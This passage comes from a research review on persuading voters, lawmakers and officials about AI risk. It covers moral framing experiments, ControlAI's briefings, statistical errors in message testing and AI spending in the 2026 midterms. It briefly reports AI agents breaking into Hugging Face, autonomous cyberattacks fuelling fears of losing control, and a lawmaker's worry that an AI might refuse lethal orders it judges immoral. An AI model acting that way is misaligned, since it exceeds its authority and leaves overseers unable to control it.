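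*The moral roots of environmental attitudes* (Feinberg and Willer, 2013) found that environmental campaigners mostly talk about care. Raters scored 232 newspaper opinion articles from 0 to 6 on each concern, and care averaged 2.47 and purity 1.24. Feinberg and Willer then randomly assigned 308 people, recruited through Craigslist, to read one of three texts. One described harm to nature and urged people to protect it, another described contamination and urged them to clean it up, and the third was a history of neckties.

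The purity text raised conservatives' concern for the environment by 0.39 points on an attitude scale compared with the necktie text, and by 0.60 compared with the care text. It had no significant effect on liberals. Among people who read the purity text, liberals and conservatives no longer differed significantly in their attitudes or their support for environmental laws, though a smaller gap remained in belief in global warming.

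That is a real difference in response, large enough to show in a small sample. But each text had only about 100 readers, and the "conservatives" were not very conservative. On a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), participants averaged 3.06. Feinberg and Willer estimated the answers of people one standard deviation to the right of that, at 4.38, just past the midpoint. The texts also came with different photographs, so a picture of someone drinking dirty water may have contributed to the difference. And about a third of the 0.60 comes from the care text doing slightly worse among conservatives than the necktie text did.

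Later tests are mixed, and the larger American ones are mostly discouraging for the simple version of the idea.

- Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?*, gave 705 Americans a message based on loyalty, authority or purity, or a plain environmental message. None of the three did better than the plain one at narrowing the political gap in people's plans to conserve resources or their interest in learning more. In a pilot, about two thirds of readers had correctly identified the value behind each message, so the messages did convey their values.
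- Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, tried to replicate Wolsko and colleagues' *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (2016), which had used appeals to patriotism and civic duty. In two studies, appeals to conservative values didn't close the gap between liberals and conservatives.
- *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025) partly replicated Feinberg and Willer's result among 699 Turkish speakers.
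- The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports on a test of 17 messages. One about protecting the purity of the land led Republicans to donate and to commit to divestment. So did a message that collective action has worked before and feels good, which was the most consistently effective of the 17 and didn't depend on conservative values.

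The results may differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Kim and colleagues measured people's plans for personal actions, such as recycling, while Feinberg and Willer measured attitudes and support for laws. Kim and colleagues also compared their messages with another environmental message rather than with a message about neckties. That is a harder test, and a more useful one for a campaign that will send some message anyway.

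The closest precedent for a national-security message to conservatives is a 2020 experiment by Hurst and Stern, included in the review by Kim and colleagues. Conservatives who read a text arguing that dependence on oil from countries linked to terrorism "puts our national security at risk" were more supportive of moving away from fossil fuels than those who read about pollution, but there was little sign of a change in what they planned to do. The text also appealed to several other values, including economic liberty, so the security argument may not explain the difference.

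*Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, June 2026 preprint) questions the assumption that liberals and conservatives prioritize different moral values. In three experiments with 3,455 people, most liberals and most conservatives said care and compassion mattered most to them. Matching a climate message to each person's own top value modestly increased concern and policy support across the political spectrum. Messages based on a wrong assumption about a person's top value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

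A campaign usually knows a voter's party but not their values, so it would be guessing the values from the party, the kind of guess that backfired. If the result holds for AI, a message about protecting children is safer to show Republicans than one about purity or national strength, at least when the campaign knows only their party.

There are two further reasons to doubt that reframing would help with AI. First, reframing is meant to close a gap between the parties, and they hardly differ on human control. It could become more useful if Republicans keep moving away from Democrats on the pace of AI development. Second, moral language may have a drawback. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* describes three experiments, with 4,756 Americans in total, on messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Moral and nonmoral arguments both persuaded people,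 but the moral ones made people see the issue in more moral terms, which can make them less willing to compromise. A testing law that needs votes from both parties may do better with the nonmoral argument.

### Who delivers the warning

Feinberg and Willer offered another explanation for their result, that conservatives who read about purity may have trusted the text because they assumed a fellow conservative had written it. If so, the speaker matters more than the values, and a campaign should focus on finding the right person to deliver one message. The evidence that Kim and colleagues review is divided here too, with two studies finding that conservatives responded to environmental messages from other conservatives and two finding no such effect.

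Bin Oslan's experiment is a cleaner test because everyone read the same warning. In October 2023, 3,281 Americans read that the risk of conflict with China was the highest since the end of the Cold War, and that China was spying on Americans and could launch cyberattacks on power grids and gas pipelines. The text attributed the warning to a non-partisan, Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning think tank. People then rated six restrictions, such as banning certain social media platforms for national security, on seven-point scales.

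Bin Oslan expected people to accept restrictions more readily when their own side gave the warning. Over the whole sample, the think tank's political label made no significant difference to any of the six answers, but the party results were significant for three. The table shows how far each party's average moved when the label was partisan instead of non-partisan.

| Proposal | Republicans, Democratic source | Republicans, Republican source | Democrats, Democratic source | Democrats, Republican source |
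|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back politicians who would ban certain platforms | −0.43 | −0.18 | +0.02 | −0.14 |
| Inspect social media content more often | −0.38 | −0.27 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Let the president ignore the Supreme Court on security | −0.11 | −0.30 | +0.04 | +0.14 |

Republicans were less willing to accept restrictions after a warning with a Democratic label, but a Republican label also lowered their support. On these questions, the non-partisan think tank did best with Republicans, and Democrats hardly reacted to any label. These results give some evidence for avoiding spokespeople from the opposing party, but no evidence for recruiting them from the audience's own party.

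Even that evidence is weak. The experiment had about 2,500 Republicans and Democrats, or roughly 420 per party for each version of the warning. On a yes-or-no question, that would give a margin of error of almost ten points on the difference between the parties. Bin Oslan made 12 party comparisons, and three were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. None of the three would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests. Everyone read the warning, so the experiment also can't show whether the China threat made people more willing to accept restrictions.

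A think tank is also a weak partisan signal, as bin Oslan acknowledges. Most people don't have feelings about think tanks the way they do about Trump. But some earlier studies used stronger partisan signals and didn't find that a foreign threat changes how far apart the parties are. Myrick (2021), for example, attributed warnings about China to the Trump administration to test whether a threat would bring the parties together, and found no significant effect in either direction. This research gives little support to advocates who hope that a security message will unite Republicans and Democrats on AI.

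Voters don't yet strongly favor either party on AI, which gives advocates some freedom in choosing a speaker. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party to handle AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better at it. In an April 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), 51% of voters said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans would. Among Republicans, 13% chose the Democrats.

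Bin Oslan suggests that a partisan label may have reminded people who was in power. Joe Biden was president at the time, and Republicans were being asked to give his government more control. Now that Trump is president again, a security warning that asks for more federal power over AI might instead put off Democrats, even though they more often want strict rules. In Pew's March 2025 survey, only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% trusted the European Union to do it.

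## Officials, experts and the military as audiences

Advocates often aim national-security messages at people who make policy or carry it out, such as lawmakers, their staff, civil servants and military officers. Voter polls include very few of them. The evidence about these audiences comes from a few surveys, an email experiment and advocates' accounts of their own meetings.

### Local officials and AI experts

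*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports two surveys of elected county, municipal and township officials, one in spring 2022 (524 respondents) and one a year later, after the release of ChatGPT (504 respondents). Between the surveys, the share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which narrowed the gap between the parties from 32 points to 16. The overall rise of 18 points exceeds its margin of error of about six points, but the researchers can't be sure that ChatGPT caused it.

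The officials were least certain about the subjects that a national-security message raises. When asked how AI would affect international conflicts, 26% said they didn't know, and 24% said the same about the chance of a war between great powers. More than half (52%) didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought it unlikely that they would have to make any in the next few years. A warning about hostile states might therefore persuade many of them, or it might confirm their impression that AI is the federal government's job.

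These surveys are now mainly of historical interest, since the last one took place three years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, which is also dated, compared 120 AI experts with 400 registered voters. Voters rated AI risks as both more likely and more harmful than the experts did, especially for misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons. So a message about terrorists may do better with voters than with the researchers whom officials consult. Both groups thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones but would do more damage.

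The expert half of the comparison is weak. The researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published at three leading machine-learning conferences and offered them $50 for ten minutes. Only 120 (1.5%) took part, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI risk. Their expertise in machine learning also gives them no special knowledge of terrorism.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a newer study, found little agreement among experts on which AI risks matter most. It asked 272 experts to choose the three risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, about twice the 12.5% expected if everyone had picked at random, followed by centralization of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. An advocate could accurately tell officials that weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, but nearly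 three quarters of the experts left that risk out of their top three. The study can't show whether experts have moved towards the voters' view of misuse since 2024, because it asked different people a different question.

### An experiment on state legislators

Only one framing experiment on AI appears to have used lawmakers as subjects. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email webinar invitations to about 7,300 US state legislators, each of whom was randomly assigned one of six versions. The control email gave only basic information about the think tank. The others offered either expert information or a story, and emphasized either the economic and geopolitical side of AI or its social and ethical side. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police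 wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition error.

The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks, registrations and attendance. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, report that expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control email, and stories by 34%. These are proportional increases, not percentage points. The economic and ethical emails did equally well, and Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, add that this was true in both parties.

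This is mild evidence that lawmakers pay attention to AI even when it isn't presented as a matter of competition. But a click measures only interest, and a legislator who wants to outpace China might open the same story as one who fears an arms race. The researchers also grouped the China story with other economic messages, and none of the emails they describe warned of catastrophe.

### Advocates' accounts of briefings

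The most detailed first-hand accounts come from the advocacy group ControlAI. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings for British lawmakers between September 2024 and February 2026 (García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*). Of the lawmakers briefed, 42% sat in the House of Commons, 35% in the House of Lords, and 22% in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The group asked them to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

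When ControlAI first showed its statement to staffers and members of Parliament, those staffers and members predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 lawmakers have since signed. This is a good reason to distrust insiders' guesses about what lawmakers will accept, but it doesn't show that the extinction argument persuaded the signatories, because the statement also warns that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and praises specialized AI for boosting growth and public services.

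ControlAI describes the signatures in two ways. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, says that the signatories acknowledged the concern about extinction. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, describes them as lawmakers who recognize superintelligence as a national-security threat. Both descriptions are accurate, and nobody can tell from the signatures which part of the statement mattered more.

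In May 2025, García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed. A year later the rate was about 48.5%, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Its authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. The briefings may have improved, or the news may have made the danger more believable. Recruitment also became easier once 40 to 50 lawmakers had signed, because supporters began to introduce colleagues.

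The briefings probably don't account for all of ControlAI's signatures. A signing rate of about 48.5% across 160 meetings would give 78 signatures, but ControlAI had 125 by 5 May 2026. Some lawmakers signed by email, and some signed in person before their meeting began. Without a control group, the signing rate doesn't measure how persuasive the briefing was.

lgonza calls the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. That depends on whom one counts. ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster were almost equally divided between the two houses, or about 46 members of the Commons in 16 months. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 in about a year, though its cause was already popular.

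García Martínez's advice on opening a briefing is more useful than the signing rate. When she starts by saying that AI poses an extinction risk, lawmakers ask her to prove it, so she instead shows them the Center for AI Safety's statement and its signatories, who include the heads of the leading AI companies. Warnings from such executives did not move conservatives in Engagious's dial tests. One reason for the difference may be that a briefer can answer objections. When lawmakers suggest that the executives are hyping their products, García Martínez points to scientists with no stake in the companies and to employees who gave up equity to speak out.

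She noticed little difference between parties, and says that a lawmaker's background, such as training in computer science or experience with environmental policy, mattered more. One lawmaker stopped her halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions possible actions earlier in the conversation.

Some of ControlAI's supporters have proposed a law that uses security language. In March 2026, a cross-party group of members of Parliament proposed an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. The definition of an emergency covers serious damage to national security, large-scale disruption of infrastructure and severe harm to human life. In the United States, ControlAI tells members of Congress that superintelligence poses "global and national security risks" and asks for a worldwide ban on developing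 it.

The briefings don't show how lawmakers respond after hearing the other side. Industry and other supporters of AI had at least 530 documented meetings with British ministers about AI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, tried a different set of arguments on American conservatives. He told the 2025 National Conservatism conference in Washington that superintelligence would be disastrous for survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He spent most of the talk on the last four because, he said, many people seem unconcerned about extinction. He also compared the AI race with China to racing off a cliff. Miller thought the talk went well, citing good questions and interest from conservative media. But nobody measured the audience's opinions, and listeners who disliked the talk had less reason to approach him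 afterwards.

### What losing control means to Congress and the military

Members of Congress have begun to raise loss of control themselves. *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes a House hearing on why American AI must lead, at which the senior Democrat played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army". A Republican asked about strategic surprise from automated AI research. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that by September 2026, lawmakers in both parties were proposing policies amid concern that developers were losing control of their models. That concern followed several cyber incidents, so it is hard to attribute to anyone's message.

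The phrase "uncontrollable AI" can also mean the opposite of what advocates intend. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April roundtable where the Republican John McGuire's worry about losing control was that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. An advocate who warns a defense audience about uncontrollable AI without saying what the system would do might win support for more obedient weapons.

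No published study appears to have tested a message about losing control of AI on military officers or other defense professionals. The closest, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), reports a May 2025 experiment on how future officers use AI advice, with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries who had done the same task in an earlier study.

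The cadets were less likely than the public to trust the algorithm too much or too little. Kahn and colleagues think military training and exposure to AI may explain this, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also volunteers from a single course who earned a few bonus points for taking part, and most of the comparison group wasn't American.

The result gives advocates a reason to be precise with military audiences, because officers may know of cases where people trusted a machine too little. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Officers could cite that case against a message that simply urges humans to overrule machines. A message about a system that hides its actions from its operators might avoid that objection, but nobody has tested either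 message.

### How far voter results carry over

Direct tests on officials are rare, so it helps to know whether officials respond to experiments as voters do. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 treatment effects from 26 studies that had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on elites such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The effects on the two groups differed significantly in 39 cases, and in only 19 (12%) after he corrected for the number of comparisons.

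Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that most of the experiments hadn't moved either group. Only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public and 30 on elites. This is a reason for caution, because a message that affects neither group will look as if it affects both alike. Of the 28 treatments that moved the public, 12 (43%) had a significantly different effect on elites, and of the 30 that moved elites, 19 (63%) had a different effect on the public.

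Those percentages probably exaggerate the differences, because in a small sample of officials only an unusually large effect, often partly due to luck, reaches significance. But small samples can also hide differences. With *m* officials and *k* voters in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the two effects is roughly

0.98 × √(2/*m* + 2/*k*)

With 50 officials and 500 voters per group, a message's effects on the two audiences would have to differ by about 21 percentage points to be significantly different. If a message moved officials by 20 points and voters by five, the 15-point difference would not be significant.

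Most experiments on AI messages have found small effects on voters, which makes them similar to the experiments that are poor guides to how officials respond. Without better evidence, voters' responses are a reasonable first guess at lawmakers' responses, but they are a weak basis for choosing between two messages that performed similarly.

Kertzer also compared the foreign-policy opinions of leaders and the public over several decades. The correlation between them ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 across years, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences. Leaders therefore seem to differ from the public largely because of their demographics rather than their office. A campaign could guess officials' views better from voters with similar backgrounds than from the public as a whole, although AI is newer than most of the issues in Kertzer's data.

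Officials also misjudge voters. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026) found that elites underestimate how much the public responds to cues from international organizations, mostly because they rely on stereotypes of the public. This gives advocates a reason to bring polls to briefings, as García Martínez does. But a poll may correct an official's beliefs about voters without changing the official's position. In research described in Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public*, politicians overestimated their constituents' financial struggles, and correcting this error hardly changed the politicians' opinions.

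### Why officials are hard to test

If a tenth of the 535 voting members of Congress joined an experiment with two groups, each group would have about 27 people, and the margin of error on the difference would be about 27 percentage points. That response rate might be optimistic, given that 1.5% of the AI experts answered a paid survey. The West Point study got a 45% response rate by having the course director send the invitation and offer the bonus points.

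A staff member might also fill in an official's survey, or a lawmaker might give the party's position instead of their own. Serving officers may be reluctant to criticize government policy. Face-to-face meetings make it clear who is answering, but García Martínez says that parliamentarians are too polite to tell her a meeting wasted their time, so she pays attention to what they do, such as signing the statement or introducing a colleague.

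Schiff and Schiff avoided some of these problems by recording how legislators reacted to an ordinary email, so nobody had to agree to take a survey. Similarly, a group that briefs lawmakers could open a random half of its first meetings with national security and the other half with extinction, then compare how many lawmakers sign. ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, according to Andrea. With that many, a gap of about 12 percentage points in the share who signed would have been distinguishable from chance.

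## Errors that make a message test misleading

Randomly assigning messages, in briefings or surveys, removes only some sources of error. A randomized test can still overestimate the effect of its best-performing message, or detect a change of mind that disappears within weeks.

### The luckiest of eighteen

Suppose a campaign tests 18 messages, the number that Trippenbach and colleagues ranked, and all 18 are equally good. If it tests each message on a group of about 625 people with a yes-or-no question, each result has a standard error of about two percentage points, so chance typically pushes it about two points above or below the truth. The campaign will choose the message whose result chance raised the most.

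On average, the chosen message will look better than it is by

*c* × standard error

where *c* grows with the number of messages. For 18 messages it is 1.82, so the winner will look about 3.6 points better than it is. With five messages the error would be 2.3 points, and with 1,000, roughly the number of videos in Blue Rose Research's pooled experiments, it would be 6.5. (Blue Rose compared the averages of whole topics, which reduces the problem a great deal.) A campaign that tests more messages is more likely to find a good one, but it will also overestimate the one it finds by more.

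Real messages do differ, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine. If *s* is the standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the messages' true effects, the best guess is

true lead over the average ≈ apparent lead × τ² / (τ² + *s*²)

If the standard deviation of the true effects equals that of the chance errors, half of the apparent lead is real. If it is a quarter as large, only about 6% is.

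Luck had little effect on the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues because each message appeared thousands of times. If all 18 messages had been equally effective, luck would have given the top one a score of only about +0.02. Luck can distort rankings much more in experiments with a few hundred people per message.

A message can win a test by chance, so the remedy is to test the winner again on new people and report only the second result. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a set of studies from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, found evidence that a message appealing to reciprocity made people more willing to follow health guidelines. When the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions, they found no significant effect. They thought the earlier result might have been a false positive, or that Americans' views of the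 pandemic might have hardened in the meantime.

In one study, all four messages tested did better than no message, but none consistently did better than a standard public health message. Most experiments on AI messages compare them only with no message, which is an easier test to pass.

### How much messages really differ

The size of the winner's error depends on how much the true effects of messages vary, and the best evidence on that comes from election advertising. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analyzed 146 experiments that the testing company Swayable ran for Democratic and left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 video ads and about 500,000 people. Swayable gave the researchers every candidate-persuasion experiment it had run, so campaigns could not withhold failed tests.

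The table gives the average effect of an ad on vote choice, measured right after people watched it, and the standard deviation of the true effects. The 2018 standard deviation comes from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* because the figure in the article's text is a misprint. The last column applies the formula above to an ad that seems 3.6 points better than average, with a standard error of two points.

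| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects | Likely true lead of an ad that seems 3.6 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 points | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

Ads for less familiar candidates vary more in how well they persuade, presumably because voters have more to learn about them. This is somewhat encouraging for people who test AI messages, since many voters are still forming a view of AI. But Hewitt and colleagues left out ads about issues, so we can't tell from their study whether AI messages vary as much.

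An earlier study, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), found even less variation. It tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 Americans in 59 experiments over eight months, with a control group that watched a car insurance ad. On average, an ad moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on vote choice was not statistically significant. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones, and Republicans, Democrats and independents responded by similar amounts. The researchers advised campaigns to think carefully before paying to tailor ads to particular audiences.

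Both studies found small differences between ads, but Hewitt and colleagues argue that small differences can still be worth paying to find. In their data, an ad is commonly about 50% more or less effective than average, and that difference adds up when a campaign shows the ad to millions of people. They simulated a Senate campaign in which advertising costs $200 per vote gained, producing an ad costs $15,000, and testing costs $2.50 per participant. With a $1 million budget, testing would add about 1,600 votes to the 5,000 the campaign would otherwise gain. With $5 million, it would add about 15,200 votes to the 25,000 the campaign would otherwise gain.

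The advantage therefore goes mainly to large campaigns. At those prices, testing five ads on 1,000 viewers each, with a comparison group of 1,000, would cost $90,000 before any real audience saw them, more than many advocacy groups could justify. Written messages are much cheaper to produce.

### Theories and professionals as substitutes for testing

A campaign could save the money it spends on testing if it knew in advance what kind of message works. Hewitt and colleagues checked many popular theories by having research assistants code each ad for features such as tone, messenger, the emotions it tried to arouse and whether it offered facts. Of 39 possible patterns, only one held in every set of elections they checked. Pushier ads did more for opinions of a candidate, though not for vote choice. Other features, such as anger, enthusiasm and testimonials from ordinary people, predicted success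 in some elections but not others.

It is a mistake to treat any single AI result as a general rule, including the findings that hopeful articles do well and that stories about individual victims beat statistics. The evidence doesn't prove that no general rules exist, because nobody randomly assigned the ads' features, and an angry ad differs from a cheerful one in many ways besides tone.

Professional judgement doesn't make up for a misleading test either. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organizations to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. These practitioners did no better than members of the public, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

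In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioral science practitioners and laypeople forecast the effects of seven messages about masks. The academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, and the forecasts were somewhat related to the results, but every group overestimated the effects. Researchers who overestimate effects recruit too few people. If they plan for a ten-point effect and the true effect is three points, they will recruit at most about a ninth of the people needed to detect it.

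Rankings such as MaxDiff are another shortcut, and they can't replace an experiment. They are still a reasonable way to discard weak messages before one, because earlier research summarized in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* found that messages people like often persuade them.

The testing company Swayable tells clients in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that an issue's average score is not very informative, because it mostly reflects the quality of the ads that campaigns happened to test. It adds that the top 10% of ads persuade whatever their topic. But the top tenth of any large set of tests would look persuasive even if every ad were equally good, so this is the winner's error again unless Swayable corrected for luck.

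### Effects that fade

Nearly all the AI experiments measured responses within minutes of the message. A campaign needs the effect to last until a vote, and the evidence from elections is discouraging. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 field experiments on real campaign contact with voters and estimated an average effect of zero on their choice of candidate. Kalla and Broockman argue that contact well before election day can persuade voters but the effect wears off, and that contact close to election day doesn't persuade them. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) call this account stark.

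Coppock, Green and Porter also ran their own field experiment, in which they randomized online ads across precincts, the small areas in which officials count votes, and compared the precincts' Democratic vote share. The ads appeared more than 1.1 million times and had a small effect.

These experiments concern candidates in general elections, where most voters know which party they will choose. Opinions on a testing law are probably easier to change. Campaigns have also found exceptions. Kalla and Broockman describe one from Oregon's 2008 Senate race in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017). An abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its view, then mailed them the news that the sitting senator did not. This mattered to them and they had not known it, and some changed their vote. An AI campaign could do something similar by telling voters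 who want safety testing that their representative voted against it.

To keep their simulations realistic, Hewitt and colleagues divided the survey effects by about 100, which assumes that every ad's effect shrinks in the same proportion between a survey and real life. If some messages fade faster than others, a message that comes second on the day could be ahead a month later. The researchers say there is little evidence on whether messages fade at different rates. Testers can address this by contacting the same people again some weeks later and asking the same questions without showing them the message.

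### The people who answer

Participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. This problem is most serious when the questions reveal the study's purpose, such as when people are asked how much a text changed their minds. It seems weaker in ordinary survey experiments than many feared. Mummolo and Peterson (2019) found that telling some participants what the researchers expected did not noticeably change the results. A control group doesn't remove the problem, because only the people who read a message can guess which way it is meant to push them. Researchers can reduce it by placing the AI questions among questions on other subjects.

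Tests on paid online panels can also mislead because people drop out. In the 2016 ad experiments, an average of 42% of the people who started a survey did not finish it, and the researchers relied on weighting to make the rest resemble the country. Dropout before people see a message makes the sample less representative, but dropout caused by the message is worse because it makes the groups differ. Hewitt and colleagues could check for this second problem in 22 surveys. About 4% of participants left after seeing a video, and in only one survey the choice of video clearly affected how many finished.

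Discarding "no opinion" answers can also make a message test misleading. In the 2018 surveys, people who had watched an unrelated video were more likely to answer "no opinion" about a candidate than people who had watched an ad, probably because they didn't recognize the name. Discarding those answers means comparing everyone in one group with the better-informed part of the other. The same could easily happen with AI, where "not sure" is a common answer. It is safer to keep those people in the calculation and report the share of the whole group that supports a rule.

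Researchers also need to remove careless participants before showing them any messages. The 2025 experiment with articles on AI's risks and benefits removed them afterwards.

### What sponsors choose to publish

Coppock and colleagues showed how publishing only statistically significant results can mislead. In their 59 experiments, only four effects on opinions of the candidates were statistically significant. Three were in the wrong direction, a large one in early May and two in October, and the fourth was a large effect in the right direction near election day. The largest positive estimate was 0.43 on the five-point scale, which *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects from "more than +0.5". If only the four significant results had been published, theorists could have invented reasons why ads backfire in May and work in late October. Together, the 59 results look like small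 effects plus chance.

Most tests of AI messages come from groups that want a particular answer, and nobody knows how many tests they have run without publishing. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organizations that want to mobilize the public, and their paper presents its survey as validating an argument it makes from psychology. But a result that will annoy a sponsor's allies deserves somewhat more trust than one that will please them. Trippenbach and colleagues expected their conclusion to surprise people in the AI safety community, many of whom became involved because of warnings about extinction.

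A sponsor can protect itself from suspicion by registering the full list of messages and questions before the survey and publishing all the results, including those for messages that did poorly. Registration works only if readers compare the plan with the report, and few do. It is easier to check whether the report gives a score for every message tested.

### News that arrives during a test

The Hugging Face break-in became fully known while Engagious was rewriting its script between two rounds of dial tests, so the company could use it. If a group had published its findings in early July, its advice that voters find runaway AI implausible might have been out of date within weeks.

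Test results seem to stay accurate longer in quieter times. Coppock and colleagues tested seven ads in more than one week of the 2016 campaign, and each worked about equally well every time. Hewitt and colleagues reanalyzed several experiments in which researchers had retested policy ads six months later, and the ads that did better the first time tended to do better the second time. The ranking of a set of messages may therefore last longer than the size of their effects. Researchers can include one old message, word for word, in every new round to help them tell whether results changed because the public changed or because the messages did.

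### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

The congressional elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which candidates and AI companies spent heavily on a fight over AI. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, counted 136 races for Congress or governor with ads about holding those companies to account (*The AI Election*, 2026). Democratic campaigns ran such ads in 125 races and Republican campaigns in 28. By some estimates the ads cost $60 million. The group found only two Democratic ads from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech.

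The group argues that more than 130 campaigns can't be wrong about a message, because campaigns test messages thoroughly before spending so much on them. Thorough testing is plausible in close races, since Swayable alone ran experiments in every Senate race that forecasters called a toss-up in 2020 and 2022. But the tests remain private, and a test that picks the best of a campaign's ads doesn't show that the ad's subject was a good choice. Consultants also copy one another and are poor forecasters.

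The count also doesn't measure concern about catastrophe. The group's listed search terms include "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but not "artificial intelligence". A typical ad blamed data centers for high electricity bills, as the Democrat Mary Peltola did in Alaska's Senate race. Some ads warned about the dangers of AI itself, but the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington, which are similar to the consumer-protection message.

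The AI industry's ads are even less useful as a test, because many never mentioned AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Super PACs are committees that can raise unlimited money to influence elections. Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict AI rules, received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Its ads praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Groups funded by its rival Public First Action, which wants safety rules and received $40 million from Anthropic, also praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience.

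The two networks spent most of their money on primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they spent $50.7 million on these contests, including $21.3 million on the New York Democrat Alex Bores. Only 5% of their direct spending went to competitive races in the general election. Sledge's sources attribute the retreat to public anger at data centers and job losses. Leading the Future told reporters that money is more effective in primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarizes a TechCrunch article. The network spent $8 million of the Bores total against him, and he lost. If the two counts match, about $13 million went to supporting him, so the side that spent more lost.

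In November, the industry's riskier bets failed. Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina lost despite $4.8 million from two committees, and two Republican House candidates who had each received more than $500,000 also lost. Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But most of the industry's money had gone to candidates who were expected to win, and dozens of them did. Most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost. Democrats had a good year, which explains both sets of losses without AI as a factor.

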